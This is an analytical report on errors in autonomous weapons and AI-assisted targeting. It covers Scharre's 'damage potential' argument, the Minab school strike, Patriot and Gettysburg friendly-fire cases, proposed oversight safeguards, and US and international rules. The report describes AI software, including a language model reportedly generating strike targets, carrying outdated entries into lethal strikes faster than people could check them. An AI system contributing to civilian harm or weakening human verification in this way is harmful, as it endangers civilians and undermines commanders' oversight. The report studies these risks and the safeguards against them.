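Scharre wrote his 2016 paper at CNAS, a Washington think tank. He assumed that autonomous weapons would work properly under most conditions and accepted that they might fail less often than weapons under human control. He was concerned about how much harm they could do when they failed.

He calls this a weapon's damage potential, the harm it could do before somebody corrects it. It depends on the warhead, the type of target, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board, the weapon's reach and the time until a person can step in. Because identical weapons are likely to share a software flaw, he argues that militaries should add up the damage potential of all the identical weapons in use at the same time.

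He illustrates this with weapons that might all use the same radar-seeking sensor. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has chosen. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, so a faulty sensor has far more opportunity to find a friendly radar. Either weapon can hit only one radar. A hypothetical autonomous drone could carry several missiles and search for 8 to 24 hours, and it could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, they could stop the attacks after the first mistake.

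Scharre argues for human control partly on the grounds that people "tend to be idiosyncratic", so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides watched the same airliner and reached opposite conclusions, which supports his argument. But the Gettysburg's crew, working from one faulty picture, made the same mistake twice within about a minute. Variety between crews helps only if different crews make the decisions, and a standing order such as "unknown assumed enemy" can remove much of that variety even without software.

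He also argues that human control kept the Patriot shootdowns from becoming mass friendly fire. This is plausible, especially since he notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But the operators' contribution is hard to separate from the effects of working IFF equipment on most aircraft and the commanders' decision to put launchers on standby.

Scharre's arithmetic on rare faults needs some care because it counts observations rather than flights. He writes that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friend could cause hundreds of losses in a campaign if it met friendly forces millions of times. The millions come from the Defense Science Board's estimate of how often Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft. But several batteries watching the same jet with the same criteria will mostly be right or wrong together, and they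 can shoot it down only once. Applied to the 41,000 flights instead, a 1 in 10,000 chance gives about four losses. That is still twice the actual number, and Scharre's general point holds, because a safety rate of 99.99 per cent sounds much better than the loss of four jets.

Scharre also worries about errors that set off other errors. He compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and an American share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Exchanges can suspend trading, but war has no equivalent safeguard. None of the cases in the table is on that scale, but there are small examples. A false missile warning led the Missouri to launch the chaff that drew the Jarrett's fire, and a Patriot radar that locked on to a friendly F-16 provoked the pilot into attacking it.

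### Critics of AI targeting in 2026

The newer criticism concerns software that helps people choose targets. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI did not need to misidentify the school at Minab to contribute to its destruction. In their view, AI carried a faulty entry into an operation faster than people could verify the entry.

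Like other critics of Maven, Woodcock and Dorsey object to its speed. They add that the software's polished display hides where the data came from, so people approve targets more than they investigate them. They defend slower methods because delays give staff time to doubt.

Their strongest evidence is about the database. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a Sky documentary that analysts should have reviewed developed targets every three to five years, but records went much longer without review. He also said staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If he is right, Minab was probably not the only wrong entry.

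Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that US forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds, and that Grok, a language model made by xAI, generated 2,000 of them. They add that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If one target in 1,000 were wrong and nobody caught the errors, 5,000 strikes would include about five on wrong targets, and the targets generated in four days at the higher rate would include about 96 wrong ones.

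In this example, "amplify" means that the total number of wrong strikes rises, which is what matters to the people living near the targets. The total rises because there are more strikes, and each one is exactly as likely to be wrong as before. Woodcock and Dorsey give a plausible reason for the error rate to rise too, that there is less time to check, but they do not measure its effect.

How the school got onto the final list is also uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary US assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Albergotti's sources said the site came from a list the military had built over decades. Both accounts involve outdated intelligence, and both could be true if software drew on the older list. The critics' argument is stronger if software selected the site,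 because it would then have turned an old mistake into a new recommendation without anyone deciding to do so.

The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions and act reasonably. Woodcock and Dorsey also argue that if thousands of fast strikes become normal, lawyers may come to accept less checking as reasonable. Errors would then be harder to correct, because each one would look less like a failure. This prediction will take years of legal practice to test.

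### The case for machines

Many of the errors in the table began with human slips, such as swapping two digits when tired or calling out a falling distance that listeners mistake for height. Automating a task should remove most of these slips if the data is correct and the task is well defined. Albergotti accepts that autonomous weapons might prove safer overall, even though they could also make deadly errors at scale.

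Woodcock and Dorsey reply that it is a mistake to compare machines with error-prone people, because people and machines produce the results together. They are right about target lists, where the useful comparison is between staff with the software and staff without it. Their objection applies less to a weapon like Phalanx in automatic mode, which operates mostly without human help.

Engineers can also test software before anyone uses it. A simulator can run the same rule against far more friendly aircraft than a crew will ever meet. If a fault affects at least one friendly flight in 10,000, simulating about 30,000 realistic flights gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. No army could test a human crew that thoroughly, and within a year new people would have replaced the crew it tested.

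However, tests find only the problems that arise in the simulated flights. Simulating Iraqi missiles, in any number, would not have shown that Patriot's criteria also fitted a Tornado coming in to land. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, their computers shut down. Scharre points out that everyone knew the line existed, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software. If the people who write a class description also choose the test flights, the same false assumption can shape both, and the test is then not an independent check.

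Software is also easier to correct everywhere, and the Navy intended its fix for the Gettysburg's IFF software fault to go to many other ships too. A senior officer told The War Zone that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting in and around the Red Sea. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, but it will be much harder to tell whether those have reached every crew.

The same example supports Scharre, because many ships had the fault and the fix came only after a jet was lost. Before software can be updated, someone has to notice the error, trace it to the rule or database, and have the authority to change it. At Minab, no one completed those steps in about ten years.

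### How quickly somebody notices

The comparison of 1,000 engagements assumed that nobody stops a faulty rule partway. If people stop it after 20 wrong engagements, the shared rule averages 0.2 wrong engagements, because the chance that the fault exists is 1 per cent. The separate slips still average ten, since correcting one person's slip does not prevent the next person's. At equal error rates, the shared rule has the lower average whenever someone stops it before the thousandth engagement.

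This is the best argument for automation, and it depends heavily on feedback. Suppose a faulty system carries out 100 engagements an hour, all of them mistaken. It will have made 20 mistakes if people notice the fault after 12 minutes, and 1,000 if they take ten hours. Noticing the fault can't stop weapons that are already in the air without a radio link. Losing twenty friendly jets in 12 minutes could also damage a campaign more than losing ten over several months, so a commander may reasonably prefer a higher average error rate if the errors are spread out.

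Feedback about errors is usually fastest when the victims are friendly forces. A radio call alerted the carrier group within about a minute of the Gettysburg's first shot. Feedback on target lists can be very slow. If software wrongly marks a man as a militant and a strike kills him at home, assessors can confirm the hit without discovering the mistake, so the cut-off for marking people as militants stays the same. Autonomy is therefore most likely to multiply errors when a weapon or target list works fast and its users have no reliable way to learn whom they have hit.

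## Oversight designs and the evidence for them

Armed forces can guard against a wrong target specification before anyone activates the weapon, when someone decides to fire, while the weapon is in use, and after it has hit something. Few of these safeguards have been tested in trials that compare errors with and without them. Most of the evidence comes from accident investigations in which officials concluded that a safeguard would have helped. Such conclusions tend to favour caution, because investigators can identify the friendly jet that a stricter rule would have saved but not the enemy missile that the rule might have let through.

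### Before use

**Review by people who did not write the specification** can expose assumptions that its writers share. A commander could ask the reviewers to find a friendly or civilian object that would match the description. Anyone who knew how coalition jets approached Ali Al Salem air base might have thought of the Tornado. The review takes a few days and must be done before a campaign, because there is no time for it when a missile is approaching. The evidence for this design is indirect. The RAF board found that Patriot's missile criteria were too broad, but it didn't test whether outsiders would have noticed. The Belgrade reviewers checked someone else's work but failed because both records they compared had the same origin, which shows that reviewers also need their own data.

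**Tests against friendly and civilian objects** address class descriptions that are too broad. Patriot batteries repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training before 2003, which suggests that such tests can find real faults, but the Army went to war without fixing the problem. A test protects people only if a weapon that fails it stays out of use until engineers correct the fault.

The number of tests needed depends on how many friendly objects the weapon will meet. If a commander expects 41,000 friendly flights and wants fewer than one wrongful shot on average, the error rate per flight must be below 1 in 41,000. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need about 123,000 realistic flights without an error. A simulator can produce that many radar tracks, but it is much harder to produce as many realistic pictures of muddy, camouflaged or half-hidden vehicles for a drone's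 camera. Engineers may also narrow the target description to pass the test, which would make the weapon miss more real threats. Money also limits testing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

**Expiry dates on target data** limit how long an outdated entry can stay in use. US commands already set age limits, but at Minab staff reportedly ignored warnings that the intelligence was old. Planning software could instead block an expired target until someone renews it with new evidence. If renewal didn't require evidence, a busy analyst could change the date without looking at the building. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), which cites the New York Times, officers are already expected to consult the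 National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's imagery when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is out of date. Checking that imagery would be a sensible condition for renewal because it comes from a different agency.

A command that lists 10,000 targets and spends two hours reviewing each one every two years would need 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time analysts. If a building's use changed, its entry would be wrong for about a year on average, compared with roughly ten years at Minab. With 200,000 entries, the same schedule would need nearly 120 analysts, so a command might set short expiry periods for targets in towns and longer ones for remote radar stations. The evidence for expiry dates comes from an unpublished investigation known mainly through the press, and the details of the best design are supported only by argument.

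**Fitting a description to the theatre** means including only the weapons of a given kind that the enemy is known or likely to have. The RAF board recommended this after investigating the loss of the Tornado, which involved the exact failure this is meant to prevent. The main risk is that the enemy may have a missile nobody knew about. If narrower criteria would save one two-person crew per campaign, and an unlisted missile would kill ten soldiers at a battery, they save lives on average as long as the chance of such an attack is below 20 per cent. Intelligence staff can usually say whether that chance is closer to 2 per cent or 50, though they can't calculate it exactly.

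### At the decision

A second source of identification protects against a single faulty signal or label if it is independent of the first. For an aircraft, it could be a flight plan, a camera or another unit's radar. Support for this design comes from investigations such as the one by the RAF board, which thought a wider picture of the airspace would have helped the Patriot crew.

The rule also needs to specify whether the crew may fire when the second source is missing. If they may, the rule would not have protected the Tornado, because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived and it had no second source. If they must hold fire, an enemy can protect its aircraft by jamming the second source. A reasonable compromise is to hold fire on slower objects, which leave time to check again, and allow fire on very fast ones.

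Requiring a written reason for approval is meant to prevent hasty reviews like the 20-second checks that officers described in Gaza. Writing reasons for 1,000 targets, at one minute each, would take about 17 hours of staff time. But an approver who writes "listed as naval base" has only repeated the target specification. The form should ask for a piece of evidence from outside the target file, along with its date, such as yesterday's image of military trucks in the yard.

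The case for having approvers write down their reasons rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. In the most closely related trial, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect. Written reasons would still help investigators learn what an approver had relied on. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

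Warnings that block a strike address a different problem, in which the system detects an error but staff proceed anyway. The staff time they take depends on the number of false alarms. In the invented example of 10,000 listed targets and 509 warnings, clearing each warning in half an hour would take about 255 hours. That is manageable over several weeks of planning, but not on a morning when troops are under fire.

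It makes sense to block strikes only for the gravest warnings, such as a possible school or a friendly position, and to have someone outside the strike team clear the warning, because the team that wants to attack on time has the most reason to dismiss it. The anomaly flags in the updated Maven will achieve little if staff can click past them. The best evidence for blocking is the reported behaviour of staff before Minab, and no published trial appears to have compared blocking strikes with only warning staff in real targeting.

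A system that holds fire by default will not shoot just because its supervisor is busy, confused or late. The RAF board's finding supports this design, since it concluded that Patriot's computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado after a delay. The Air Force later took control of every Patriot shot, which was the closest thing to a field trial, but there were no further missile attacks, so no one could measure how many missiles the rule would have let through. Operators can also ignore a written rule, as the one who fired on Flight 752 reportedly did, so some launchers may need a physical lock.

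### During use

Limits on area, time and number of shots cap the harm an inaccurate specification can do, though they do not make it more accurate. The case for them is mainly Scharre's argument about damage potential, plus accidents in which a limit could plausibly have helped. On the Gettysburg, for example, a required check after the first missile might have prevented the second, although the carrier group was also facing real missiles around that time.

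A limit on how often each launcher can fire can still allow many mistaken shots when launchers share an error. If 60 launchers use the same faulty target description and each may fire twice before a person has to step in, they can fire 120 times. A shared count would prevent this, but it requires communications between launchers. A simpler method is to introduce a new description on only a few launchers first, as software companies often do with updates. The other launchers would keep the old description for a while and might miss the threat the new one was meant to catch.

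Shot limits are most dangerous during a saturation attack, when an enemy sends more missiles than a defence can easily handle. A launcher that stops after two shots will not fire at a third missile. The crew should be able to lift the limit, preferably by confirming that the first two targets were real.

A stop order is meant for errors that someone has noticed but weapons are still repeating. Investigators documented delays in responding to the mistakes at Kunduz and on the Gettysburg but did not test a better stop order.

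On most firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger can call a ceasefire. Air defence crews could use a similar rule that lets anyone on the network halt firing for 30 seconds while an officer decides whether to extend the halt. Under that rule, the lawyer who saw friendly tracks near the Gettysburg could have halted firing. But a missile flying at 600 metres a second covers 18 kilometres in 30 seconds, so a crew under direct attack would need a way to override the halt. The halt order would also need a code that an enemy can't forge.

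A drone without a radio receiver cannot receive a stop order, but its permission to attack can expire after a set time. For weapons with a link, a command centre can renew the permission every ten minutes. If a fault causes 100 wrong engagements an hour, refusing to renew would limit further wrong engagements to at most about 17. However, an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming the renewal signal, so this design may suit an attack drone better than the last gun protecting a ship. The design is supported only by argument, not by empirical evidence.

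### After the shot

To find a specification error, assessors have to establish what the target was as well as whether the weapon hit it. Keeping a camera over the site for another half hour can show an ambulance, and searching local news the next morning can turn up a list of dead pupils. The extra filming takes surveillance time that commanders would often prefer to use for finding the next target.

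The case for rapid assessment rests on argument and the testimony of people who have done it. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told ProPublica that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered "comprehensive lookbacks" on errant strikes while running the Joint Special Operations Command, and had used the findings to require changes. Bryant gives no figures on whether errors fell. He also said that every command's first response to an allegation was to deny killing civilians, which is a good reason to have someone outside the unit that fired do the assessment.

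The correction then has to reach the source of the error. At Minab, an analyst's note never reached the target database, so a useful system would send each correction to the original entry and to every list copied from it. If the error is in a class description, engineers would have to update every launcher and repeat the tests, because a rushed correction can make the weapon ignore real threats.

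The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Crews may hide near misses if they expect punishment, so the repository would probably work best if reporting an honest mistake did not harm their careers.

### The US civilian-harm programme

Until 2025, staff in the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme were responsible for several of these checks. The programme began with a 2022 action plan, a year after an American missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. About 200 people worked on the programme, some 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. One former adviser put its budget at $7 million, about the price of a few Tomahawk missiles.

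Before an operation, the staff were supposed to map where civilians lived and worked, and to check and update the no-strike list. Afterwards, they were supposed to help assess reports of harm and turn the findings into training. They could therefore have addressed both outdated target data and the failure to learn from a wrongful strike.

Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of the programme is gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. The Pentagon cannot formally close the Center of Excellence without approval from Congress, but Bryant said it had no mission or budget left.

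The Pentagon and the White House did not respond to ProPublica's requests for comment, so the government's reasons are known mostly second-hand. The cuts came as the administration was shrinking the federal workforce and Defense Secretary Hegseth was making "lethality" a priority. According to ProPublica, Hegseth sees rules of engagement and similar limits as constraining the "warrior ethos", and has called military lawyers "roadblocks". Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly.

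The chilling effect is a fair concern for decisions that troops make under fire. The concern is much weaker for the no-strike list, which staff can update months before an operation. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wrote during his confirmation that commanders "see positive impacts from the program".

Former staff say they could have made a difference at Minab, where maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. They may be right, but some lost their jobs in the cuts and have an interest in saying so. Harm-mitigation teams were already working with regional commands when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, but the Minab entry was still wrong. Their detailed mapping of Iran would have started only once planning for a campaign began. No published study compares strikes with and without the programme, so its effect on civilian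 deaths is unknown.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text (Department of Defense, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks, while experts who spoke to Breaking Defense welcomed its clarifications, which imposed no major new limits on development.

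The directive distinguishes between weapons largely by what a person has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or a specific group that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group. A drone that follows one car chosen by its pilot is therefore semi-autonomous, but one that looks for any T-72 is autonomous. This boundary is sensible because it falls where a class description replaces a person's choice of object.

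Senior officials must generally approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The table compares the remedies with the directive's requirements.

| Remedy | What the 2023 directive requires |
|---|---|
| Review by outsiders | Senior review for many autonomous weapons, with exemptions |
| Tests against friendly and civilian objects | Realistic tests, and a design that accounts for risks to "non-targets"; no set number or mix of objects |
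| Expiry dates on target data | No dates; monitoring for changes in data inputs and surroundings |
| Fitting the description to the theatre | A new senior review if targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved |
| Limits on area and time | Limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions; outside them, the weapon must stop or ask the operator |
| Limits on shots | No specific limit |
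| Stop order | Clear procedures for switching functions off; no requirement for one order that reaches every unit |
| Correction after an error | A demonstration before fielding that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |

These requirements are broad, but some weapons are exempt from senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Patriot and Phalanx appear to qualify when they defend against missiles in automatic mode. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and the ordinary approval process. For other weapons, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

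There is little public evidence on how well the senior review works. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review under the 2012 version of the directive. After the revision, DefenseScoop (2023) asked repeatedly about reviews of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon gave no information.

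The directive also applies only to weapons, which seems to exclude Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs force. This would close a gap as such software becomes more independent. But the proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human action, so it would still exclude a program that proposes a school as a target to a person who then approves the strike.

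The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The annual reviews could help with specification errors if reviewers look at actual mistakes, but they could also become opportunities to remove checks.

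The Senate committee's draft bill would write the existing review process into law. It would also require ways for people to intervene in or end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang described the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain.

### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers using any weapon to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the duty is also part of customary international law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

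"Feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances at the time, so less is feasible for a pilot under fire than for a planner with a week to prepare. Commanders who attack from a distance may rely on intelligence from others, but they must still assess how reliable it is. A report for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

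The same report shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible for a specification error. It concluded that the aircrew who bombed the Chinese embassy were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not face criminal charges because another agency had given them wrong information. Each conclusion seems fair by itself, but together they leave nobody accountable for the whole chain.

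The best legal argument against the attackers at Minab is that journalists identified the school from open sources. Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar cited by Völkerrechtsblog, doubts that military staff were unable to do the same. Officials reportedly attributed the lack of fresh checks to the fast pace of the first phase of the war. That explanation is only partly convincing for a fixed building, since the United States and Israel chose when to start the war.

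Natali Gbele argues that when software helps to choose targets, commanders must verify the software's reliability as well as the target. This seems right, although a commander can hardly inspect the code. It would be more practical for the commander to see measured error rates for similar targets and to order extra checks where no such measurements exist. Article 57 does not specify these steps, so states would have to add them to their own procedures.

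### Britain, the Red Cross and Geneva

The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, of November 2024, sets "appropriate human oversight" as Britain's standard for military AI. The Cove notes that wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. These phrases leave room for judgement, which is useful for systems as different as a ship's gun and a target database. But an officer cannot work out from "appropriate" alone whether a 20-second review is long enough.

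In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians or civilian objects. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

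These limits would greatly reduce the harm from a bad class description. They would rule out an autonomous search for propane tanks in a city, because a petrol station is not military by nature. They would do less to prevent friendly fire, since the Tornado that Patriot mistook for a missile was also a military object. They would not cover target lists like the one at Minab if a person decides on each strike. The Red Cross's case for them is mainly legal and ethical, and no state has tested the whole set of limits in combat.

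States have moved slowly towards common rules. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

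The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Some observers and former military officials therefore suggest negotiating outside the UN framework. A smaller group could agree on stricter rules more quickly, but those rules would not bind the major military powers that did not join. Useful rules on testing or record-keeping might be easier to agree on than a ban, although verifying them would require governments to reveal weapons information they normally keep secret.

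### When there is no time to ask

The most serious objection to slower approval comes from air defence. If each interceptor a ship fires has an 80 per cent chance of destroying an incoming missile, 4 per cent of missiles get through when there is time for two independent attempts. If a few seconds of review use up the time for the second attempt, 20 per cent get through, five times as many.

When two Iraqi missiles struck the American frigate Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, the ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun was in standby. Automatic mode might not have stopped the missiles, but it would have removed a step the crew had no time to take. Commanders who remember the attack have good reason to resist a rule that adds another approval.

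A strong reply is that people can do most of the review when they write the rule. They can spend weeks comparing a class description with enemy missiles, friendly jets and airline routes, and the weapon can still fire within seconds. This suggests that Directive 3000.09 is wrong to exempt supervised air defences from senior review. That review takes place before forces field a weapon, so the need for speed in battle is a poor reason to skip it. A better reason might be that forces have long experience with some of these systems, but Patriot's record in 2003 shows that experience does not guarantee good criteria.

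Early review is also limited because the people who write a rule can't foresee every aircraft or fault, and the airspace changes daily. Staff could reduce this problem by running each day's flight plan through the classification software before the first take-off. In Iraq that would have meant checking more than 1,000 aircraft a day, which a computer could probably do in minutes. The check might have flagged the Tornado's return route.

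No published trial appears to have measured how many errors such a daily check would catch. The check would not cover an aircraft that strays from its plan, and a narrower rule could still let an unfamiliar missile through. When a route and a rule conflict, crews would also need to call someone with the authority to change one of them before the aircraft takes off.
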